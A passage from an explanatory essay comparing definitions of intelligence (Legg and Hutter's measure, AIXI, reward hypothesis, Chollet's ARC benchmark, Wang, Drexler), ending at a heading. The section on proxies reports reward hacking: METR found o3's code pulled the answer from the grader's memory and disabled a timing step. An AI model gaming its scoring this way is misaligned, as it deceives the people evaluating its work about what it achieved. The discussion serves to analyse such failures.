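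Yudkowsky's measure scores a single result, while Legg and Hutter's scores average reward across many environments, so the two can give different verdicts. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth round, when the stranger shoots anyone who says "yes". A sensible player who has learned the pattern says "yes" and dies, while a player who failed to spot it may say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it would be right in most environments that had looked like this for twelve rounds.

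They also leave out efficiency, which Yudkowsky made part of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and reason as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Leaving out efficiency avoids Hanson's objection about dividing by resources, but it also means that an agent with the right answers stored in an enormous table scores as well as one that works them out. An agent that learns slowly does score lower, because it loses reward while learning, but there is no penalty for practice before the test. François Chollet later raised a close objection to scoring skill.

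### A specialist and a generalist

Three environments are enough to show what the weights do: one where an agent earns reward by alternating between two buttons, the coin game, and chess. The generalist picks up simple patterns quickly but plays chess badly, while the specialist plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere. The example uses unrealistically short program lengths to keep the arithmetic simple.

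| Environment | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward | Length and weight on machine A | Length and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 0.8 | 0 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Coin game | 0.6 | 0 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 1 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine A the generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.277, and the specialist scores 1/64, or 0.016. Legg and Hutter rank real systems the same way, placing Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only keeps statistics on which actions earned reward after each observation.

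Machine B has chess built in and starts it when given the one-bit program "1". It can still run every program written for machine A if three zeros are added to the front, so the programs for all other environments are three bits longer. The generalist now scores 0.084 and the specialist 0.5, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

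### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. Hutter (2003) built it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining a theory of prediction with a theory of planning.

The prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s. AIXI starts with every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It then discards each program that contradicts what it has seen. To plan, it takes every possible course of action p and works out the total reward V(p,q) that each surviving program q would pay. It carries out the first step of the plan that maximises

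Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p,q)

and repeats the whole calculation after the next observation.

Suppose AIXI faces two levers and has earned half a point each time it pulled the left one. Assume for simplicity that only two programs fit this history. In the shorter one, the right lever gives nothing. In the other, which is two bits longer, it gives a full point every time. Two extra bits make a program a quarter as likely, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one pull left, the right lever would earn 0.2 on average and the left 0.5, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten pulls left, staying on the left earns 5 points, while trying the right lever once and then keeping to the better one earns 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries the right lever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, notes that AIXI needs no separate rule for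 exploring. It explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

The prediction half has strong guarantees. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus an amount that grows like the square root of E. Nothing comparable holds for action, as Hutter showed with two imaginary worlds. In one, choosing 1 on the first move brings full reward for ever and choosing 0 brings none. In the other, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it must choose before it has any evidence of which world it is in.

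No computer can run AIXI. To find out which programs fit its observations, AIXI would have to determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce the next output, and no general procedure can do this. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when they have settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even this is impossible for AIXI in its standard form. One reason is that it is hard to establish that two actions are exactly equally good, even though AIXI could then take either. The other is that the standard definition of long-run reward assumes that the agent survives for ever. The paper removes both obstacles by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and defining reward one step at a time, which gives a version that a program can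 approximate in this way.

AIXI can be approximated, but that is still far from making it practical. Hutter's substitute considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps, and its computing time grows as t × 2^l. When l is 100, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

AIXI also cannot represent itself or another agent like it, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this by letting agents reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

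### Rigging the reference machine

Machine B is a small version of a construction in Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). For any chosen environment, Hibbard built a universal machine that gives that environment a weight of one half and makes the combined weight of all the others as small as desired. An agent's score is then almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment, so a measure meant to capture general intelligence tests only one skill.

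Every agent can get the same score if all environments count equally, which might seem fairer than favouring simple ones. Hibbard found this for a finite set of environments, each of which is a machine that has a limited number of internal states and never returns to one it has left. Every agent's score is then the plain average of the possible rewards.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two buttons that each give a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: both buttons give 1, neither does, only the left does, or only the right does. Each button gives 1 in two of the four, so pressing either earns 0.5 on average. Experience doesn't help in the next round, because for every environment where the left button gives 1 next, there is another that has behaved identically so far but where it gives 0.

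Hibbard's proof is related to the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, which says that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Hibbard concluded only that a useful measure must favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future, though people sometimes take such results to show that general intelligence is impossible. He attributed the problem to weighting all environments equally. He did not blame the rule against repeated states, which looks artificial, because the second law of thermodynamics imposes the same rule on the physical universe. Yudkowsky's cross-domain condition also avoids giving every environment equal weight.

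Hibbard's remedy was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and maximum program length so that no single environment dominates. This would produce a usable test, but its designers would have to decide beforehand what sort of world the agent is likely to meet.

Hibbard also doubted that Occam's razor justifies the weights. The razor favours shorter programs as answers to a problem, but the programs in this formula define the problems themselves. Longer programs define harder problems, which arguably deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter could answer that with infinitely many environments the weights must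 eventually shrink towards zero, which Hibbard grants. That answer supports a weighting of roughly this shape, but not any particular one.

The most damaging result comes from a paper Hutter co-wrote, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper starts from any computable policy, however foolish, such as always pulling the left lever. It then chooses a reference machine that makes one special world very probable. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. An agent that follows the policy never finds evidence against the special world, because that world looks identical to the normal one until the agent departs from the policy. If the special world has a probability of 99%, departing is worth at most 0.01. AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that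 from doing so, and so would never try the right lever.

An AIXI built on such a machine can get close to the minimum score under another machine. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some machine. In predicting a sequence of bits, a bad machine can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

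Changing the machine alters program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which was supposed to protect Kolmogorov complexity from this kind of manipulation. It does protect pure prediction, because a bad machine causes only a fixed number of extra mistakes before the evidence outweighs the bias. But an agent that acts partly chooses what evidence it will see, and it may never take the action that would correct the bias.

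Requiring that a machine be able to imitate a normal one with few extra bits would not exclude the rigged machines, since Leike and Hutter's needs only 7 for a threshold of 1%. A normal machine needs more bits to imitate the rigged one, because the program has to spell out the favoured policy. One could require that this program be short too, but its length depends on the machine used to measure it, so one would still have to choose a machine.

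### What survives

The formula still works as a relative measure. Once people agree on a reference machine, every agent has a definite score and AIXI has the highest. But Hutter's 2003 claim that the theory has no adjustable parameters no longer holds, and neither does Legg and Hutter's claim that the score depends on no subjective criteria.

AIXI also still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, whichever machine its designer picks. In one standard class of environments, where no mistake is permanent, an ideal Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead still converges on the best behaviour. For computable environments in general, an agent called BayesExp explores deliberately, and so eventually approaches the best available reward on average, again on any machine. Leike and Hutter are unenthusiastic about this solution because BayesExp must take actions that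 it has every reason to think disastrous, and because an agent can meet the same standard by walking into a trap from which no policy could earn much.

How to choose the machine remains an open problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) warns that with a bad choice AIXI may never come to act optimally. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer, that if some classes of machines are better suited to induction, those classes cannot assign weights arbitrarily. This excludes the rigged machines but doesn't identify a natural one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that even with an agreed machine, turning the definition into a practical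 test is not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter's measure needs someone to choose its weights, just as Yudkowsky's needs someone to choose a default distribution. Both choices are judgements about which worlds matter, and a large part of the ranking depends on them. Legg and Hutter's version is still the better developed of the two, because its defenders found this weakness themselves and worked out its exact extent.

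### Choosing an objective and training on it

According to the definition, intelligent agents earn reward. Silver and colleagues hypothesise the converse, that pursuing reward leads to intelligence, because the abilities that make up intelligence help an agent earn the reward. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen would have to tell dirty plates from clean ones, remember where things go, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess.

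Lecture slides from McGill University, where co-author Doina Precup teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could serve as one overarching formulation of the problem. According to the slides, researchers had given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. They made great progress on the separate abilities but had great difficulty combining them.

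Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its authors repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point about the evidence, because with hindsight we can describe almost any ability as useful for some reward. Finding perception or language in animals therefore hardly tests the hypothesis. It is better judged as a research programme, by what people build with it.

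*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for special cases. A weighted sum cannot represent every preference, however. Suppose a cleaning robot has three routines. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If the owner's weights for the two qualities sum to 1, the third routine always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the third. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select it, so a single number can still represent a preference for the balanced routine, but only if the designer knows the owner's preferences well enough to choose that rule.

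### Which goals a reward can express

An older claim by Richard Sutton, the reward hypothesis, underlies this dispute. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Mathematicians can test this claim about goals more directly than the claim about intelligence in *Reward is enough*.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current situation, and not on what came before, cannot express some tasks. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, either left or right. Such a reward gives each turn at each junction a fixed value. The combined reward for left-left and right-right then equals the combined reward for left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four values. The two correct routes therefore cannot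 both earn more than the two wrong ones. The problem disappears if the robot's description of its situation includes its previous turn.

Abel and colleagues also found efficient methods for deciding whether a reward can capture a given task and for constructing one if it can. These methods assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly, which rules out most of the settings Silver and colleagues had in mind. Abel and colleagues also leave open whether a reward that produces the right behaviour would produce the right kind of thinking.

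*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that a person's goals must satisfy for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the claim. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two things these conditions exclude. One is incomparability, as when someone prefers neither a life in music nor a life in medicine but does not consider them equally good. The other is incommensurability, as when someone would accept no amount of money for even the smallest risk to a child. A single reward signal has to rank the two lives and put a price on the risk. The paper recommends that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not that they give up rewards.

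A defender of the hypothesis can say that goals that break these conditions are confused. Many economists would agree about the second condition, since people do drive their children to school. But this argument concerns how people ought to value things, and reward designers usually want to capture how people actually value them.

### Searching against a checker

Choosing an objective and searching for solutions that meet it has worked very well where success is easy to check. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a clear example because the user supplies the objective as code.

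A user of AlphaEvolve writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and adds an evaluator, a function that runs each candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes. The evaluator runs the changed program, and AlphaEvolve stores promising programs in the database for later rounds. The procedure resembles natural selection, except that the mutations come from a model trained on a lot of code.

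One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 grids that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve got this down to 48 for grids of complex numbers by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it achieved. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improvements to circuits in production chips.

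By 2026 the results were much larger. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many formalised in Lean. AI also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

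These results are strong evidence for the design method and weaker evidence for the definition. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without indicating how close a failed attempt came. Blind search would therefore be hopeless, so the proposals have to be good before Lean checks them, and much of the ability lies in the model that makes them. Newell and Simon would have recognised this arrangement and also looked for the intelligence in the model.

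Genewein and colleagues see a likeness between AIXI and current AI systems, in which a large model trained to predict text acts as the universal predictor, with planning and search added on top. They also say that the theory contributed little to AI's recent progress, and they leave open how closely current systems match AIXI.

### When the score stops tracking the aim

Most aims cannot be checked exactly, so builders optimise a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimising one such proxy, the reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of a language model's answers people will prefer. Since human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. They then optimised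 a language model's answers against the proxies, for instance by generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest.

As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising. The score from the stand-in for people rose at first, levelled off and then fell. For this method the curve was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the true score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Garrabrant used to measure disturbance. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is zero again when d is 5.

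This happens because an answer can get a high proxy score either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and selecting harder for high scores raises the share of overrated answers. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before answer quality began to fall. Reinforcement learning produced a similarly shaped curve.

More capable systems can also interfere with the scoring itself, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described what OpenAI's model o3 did when asked for a faster program. Its code searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer relied on. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, and in under 1% at a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the first set the model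 could see the scoring code, which METR thought might explain the difference.

By Legg and Hutter's formula, o3 did well, because the environment rewarded a low recorded time and a correct output, and o3 produced both. The formula has no term for what the designers meant the reward to represent. Whether a trained model pursues reward as a goal of its own is a separate question. A model can lower the time a timer reports without making anything faster. A proof checker leaves much less room for such tricks, because a valid proof is what people want, provided they have stated the theorem correctly.

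## Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of how the agent became able to earn it. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this confuses intelligence with the skill it produces. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. By this definition, two systems that play chess equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one learned the game in a month and the other needed a thousand lifetimes of practice.

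### Buying skill

Chollet argues that builders can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task by writing in the solution or by supplying so many examples that almost every new case resembles an old one. Either way, the system may do badly when the task changes. He cites OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions in 2019. Yet once the public could play against it, non-champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

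Chollet's measure therefore sets skill against what it took to acquire. For a single task, and without the averaging in the full version, it comes to

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty, unlike skill, are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system when the system receives it, so information that the system fails to retain counts again the next time. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. It is near zero when a program that merely fits the examples would also do the real task.

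Suppose two programs learn a new board game until each wins 80% of its games against the same opponent. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long, and the practice games reveal half of it, so the difficulty is 0.5. Both learners start with 100 of the 1,000 bits. The fast one reaches this level after receiving 400 bits of relevant information. The slow one retains little of each game and receives 4,900 bits before it plays as well. The fast learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 and the slow one 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.08, although they would tie in a league table. If programmers wrote 900 of the bits into a third player and it learned the last 100 from practice, it would score 0.4 at the same difficulty.

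Yudkowsky divided optimisation power by resources of every kind, while Chollet divides by information alone. This avoids part of Hanson's objection, because priors and experience are measured in the same unit and can be added without prices. But nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because it depends on finding shortest programs, and no general procedure can do that. Chollet's full measure also averages over a chosen range of tasks, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

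A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes Chollet's definition and accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. For example, an old doctor might diagnose brilliantly but learn new methods slowly. Chollet can say that the doctor's skill is left over from earlier intelligence, but most patients would say that the doctor is still intelligent.

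### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Since the formula cannot be calculated, Chollet designed a test to stand in for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in each pair might copy the first but with the largest shape turned red. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid in a new pair. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, which people have from early childhood. Each puzzle is also meant to be new to the solver. If solvers have the same priors and no relevant practice, differences in their scores should reflect differences in learning.

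ARC-AGI now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles than the original and is harder to solve by sheer computing power. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, although people can solve all of the games.

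By November, general-purpose models had reached 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Progress was nearly as fast in the foundation's competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 scored 24%, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 a task. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a far smaller effort, in which a small network learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

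| Version | Best general-purpose model | Smaller or offline system | A reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% (several models) | 44% (Vakde) | 67 cents for Vakde's whole run |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 91.25% (2026 competition winner) | $0.20 a task for the 2025 winner's 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 72.56% (2026 competition winner) | $18,817 for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |

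These systems learn during the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. These results are hard to explain if language models only repeat memorised answers.

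The results provide much less evidence about priors. ARC controls what a system can learn about a puzzle beforehand, but its design assumes that every test-taker starts with the same basic knowledge. A large language model starts with much of what people have written. Vakde therefore excludes large language models and argues that ARC is still unsaturated as a test of data efficiency. Nobody has worked out whether a frontier model that scores 98.5% or a tiny one that scores 44% is the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

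Cost is a poor substitute for the missing half of the formula. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. These gaps matter to anyone paying to run the systems. But cheaper chips lower the cost of a task without making the system better at learning, and the cost per task doesn't account for what the model learned in training.

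A system that learns more efficiently can cost less to run. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the run cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% for $26,098, because it solved the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer model calls.

The surrounding software made an even bigger difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, and with it the score rose to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model with the adapter still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to none. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pattern, scoring 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads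 with 81.2%. On Chollet's definition, keeping what one has worked out is a large part of learning efficiently, so the score belongs to the model and its software together, although the Next Web's title treats the adapter's contribution as separate.

Another criticism, from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that ARC may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The scores partly support this. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and in July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.78%. Part of GPT-5.6's shortfall was due to the set-up, since OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score by retaining its reasoning and condensing its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Even the tripled score is far below 92.5%, so doing well on ARC-AGI-2's grids did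 not guarantee learning ARC-AGI-3's games quickly. ARC Prize is now preparing a fourth version, about inventing new ideas. Adding versions is a reasonable way to keep the test useful, but it also means that no single version has measured as much as the definition covers.

### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, also links intelligence to learning but does not try to score it. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficiency here means that the system has finite memory and processing power, tasks can arrive at any time and have deadlines, and they can be about anything.

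AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, doesn't meet this definition at all, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang doesn't see it as an ideal that real minds approximate, since a system that never has to choose what to ignore faces a different problem from the one intelligence solves.

Wang's own reasoning program, NARS, is an example of the alternative. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which is usually n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. If three of four observed swans are white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If thirty of forty are white, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is 0.98. Confidence never reaches 1, so later evidence can always change a belief. NARS also divides its time among competing tasks and gives the best answer it has found when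 the time runs out.

This differs from maximising a fixed score because nobody specifies in advance which tasks will come or how much each is worth. A defender of optimisation can reply that scarce resources only change the problem to finding the program that would score highest on the given machine in the given time. But defining the highest score requires a list of possible tasks and their probabilities, which Wang argues the system and its designers do not have. Without such a list, Wang's definition is vague. It provides no way to compare the intelligence of two systems that have adapted to different circumstances, and it seems to count some very simple creatures as intelligent.

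### Prediction and compression

A third account is that intelligence is prediction, or equivalently compression. The two are equivalent because the better someone can predict an outcome, the fewer bits they need on average to record it. A plain record of whether it rained on each of 1,000 days takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows that it rains on one day in ten can use an efficient code that takes about 469 bits on average, and a forecaster who can tell which days will be wet needs fewer still.

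Case and Danger test how far this idea goes on ARC in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, mutating candidates and keeping the better ones. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. That is a little over half the 2025 winner's score, which was on the private puzzles, for less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Compression evidently helps solve these puzzles, but it isn't sufficient alone. The paper's title also names search and pattern-matching, and AlexNot's search relies on pattern-matchers that embody core knowledge. Chollet's formula would count these as priors, so AlexNot's low running cost doesn't necessarily make it an efficient learner.

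A more ambitious version comes from neuroscience. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error, either by changing its model or by acting. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can revise the expectation or light a fire. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) builds on this theory to describe biological intelligence as accurate prediction in the service of control.

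Poth and colleagues also state the main reservation, that "prediction is not everything to adaptive behaviour". An organism has to fit an abstract lesson back to its particular situation, and they think that having a body helps with this. They say language models are weak at this because they generalise at the expense of detail. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since weakened that criticism, because models without bodies fitted general knowledge to unfamiliar games very well. However, mistakes matter much less in games on a small grid than in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

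An older, more fundamental objection is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room until it starved. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that animals expect the conditions they evolved to live in, so a long stay in such a room would surprise them. This answer works, but only by counting what an animal needs among the things it expects, so prediction explains why the animal leaves the room only because its expectations already include the motive for leaving.

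### Whether intelligence fits on one line

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, produces a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such number is an arbitrary composite. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Goals and environments are of many kinds, and a system can do well with some and very badly with others. There is no objective way, they argue, to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure.

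Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think human abilities are a useful standard for intelligence. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Judging a language model by what it cannot do in our surroundings is a bit like a dolphin judging us by our echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and bad at others that people find easy. One absurd mistake or a high IQ score therefore shows little about a system's general ability, just as optical illusions do not show that people are stupid.

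The ARC results are a small example of the weighting problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat xAI's Grok 4.7 on the first two versions, which are puzzle sets, by 94.5% to 90.2% and 78.1% to 61.4%. Grok won on the third, which consists of games, by 10.05% to 5.81%. A plain average puts DeepSeek ahead, 59.5% to 53.9%. If the games carry 80% of the weight and each puzzle set 10%, Grok leads, 23.2% to 21.9%.

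But some comparisons need no weights. GPT-6.2 beats both models on all three versions, so it ranks above them under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Their argument rules out a complete ranking but leaves a partial one, and Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion when he tried to compare minds with different resources. How many comparisons a partial ranking allows depends on how strongly abilities correlate, which people can measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

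Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to arbitrary weightings does not apply to optimisation power on a single task. If the ranking of outcomes and the default distribution are fixed, 20 bits is more than 10, and no weighting is needed. But Yudkowsky defines intelligence across domains, and combining a machine's bits at chess with its bits at chemistry requires the kind of weighting that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary. Ord had already asked how to combine scores across domains. A single scale of general optimisation power therefore faces the same problem as a single scale of intelligence.

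This weakens the warnings about powerful AI less than one might expect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that talk of an "intelligence explosion" assumes an axis along which intelligence grows. People who worry about such an explosion could use a narrower measure instead, such as how fast AI systems improve their successors. A machine that was better than people at research and persuasion would be just as dangerous if it were bad at manual tasks such as folding laundry.

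### Whether learning is optimisation after all

Defenders of the optimisation view can reply that learning efficiently is a way of ranking high by some standard. Chollet supplies the quantity to maximise, and this standard ranks learners, whereas the earlier ones ranked moves or plans.

Much of this is right. AlexNot learns the rule of a puzzle by searching for the program with the best combination of accuracy and brevity, which is optimisation in the ordinary sense. Predictive processing also holds that the brain reduces a single quantity. For one submission in each competition, Frieder adjusted the model's parameters by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, while the agents' learning within a game happened in their notes. In such a case an optimisation process shapes the learner, which then works on the game. This explains how a procedure as blunt as gradient descent can produce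 a system that picks up new rules in a few moves. It also predicts that selecting a system for success on many varied tasks will make it quicker at tasks outside the selection, which could have turned out to be false.

However, the reply establishes a narrower claim than the slogan. A learner optimised by training may not optimise anything itself, just as the hub-label route planner came out of a long search but barely searches. Optimisation does not imply learning either. The hand-built player in the board-game example picks winning moves because programmers gave it most of the solution. Chollet set out to capture the difference between that player and a fast learner, and describing both as optimising, though true, leaves out that difference.

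The reply becomes empty if its defenders may choose the standard after seeing the behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. By such a standard, even the slow learner in the board game optimises perfectly. To make their claim testable, defenders have to name the ranking and the default distribution beforehand. For example, they could rank systems by how few practice games they need before winning 80%, and compare them with learners whose settings are random.

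Wang's adaptive systems are the hard case for the view that intelligence is optimisation. Saying that they optimise adaptation only renames what they do if nobody can state in advance which of two differently adapted systems has done better. Chollet's account does allow systems to be ranked, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is smaller than it looked. Both require efficient results across many domains, and they differ mostly over whether efficiency should be measured against information or resources in general.

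## Intelligence as a capacity without goals of its own

The definitions so far are all based on how well a system does at something, such as winning games or learning new puzzles. They don't settle whether a system that does well must have goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that it need not. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he calls intelligence "a resource for solving problems". One AI model solves geometry problems and another designs proteins, and people can copy, combine and direct such models. Drexler sees them as a pool of abilities that don't belong to any single being.

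Drexler also separates learning from doing. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do, and a person with severe amnesia may keep an expert's skills while learning nothing new. AI developers routinely separate the two, training a model first and then running copies whose parameters no longer change. Drexler counts the competence of such a copy as intelligence, whereas Chollet would call it skill produced by earlier intelligence.

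In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler objects that defining intelligence as achieving goals is too narrow, because writing an insightful answer is surely intelligent. A defender of the optimisation view can reply that an insightful answer ranks high by the reader's standard, so producing one is also optimisation. Drexler could accept this, since the standard would be the reader's and the machine would not need one of its own.

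### Services in place of an agent

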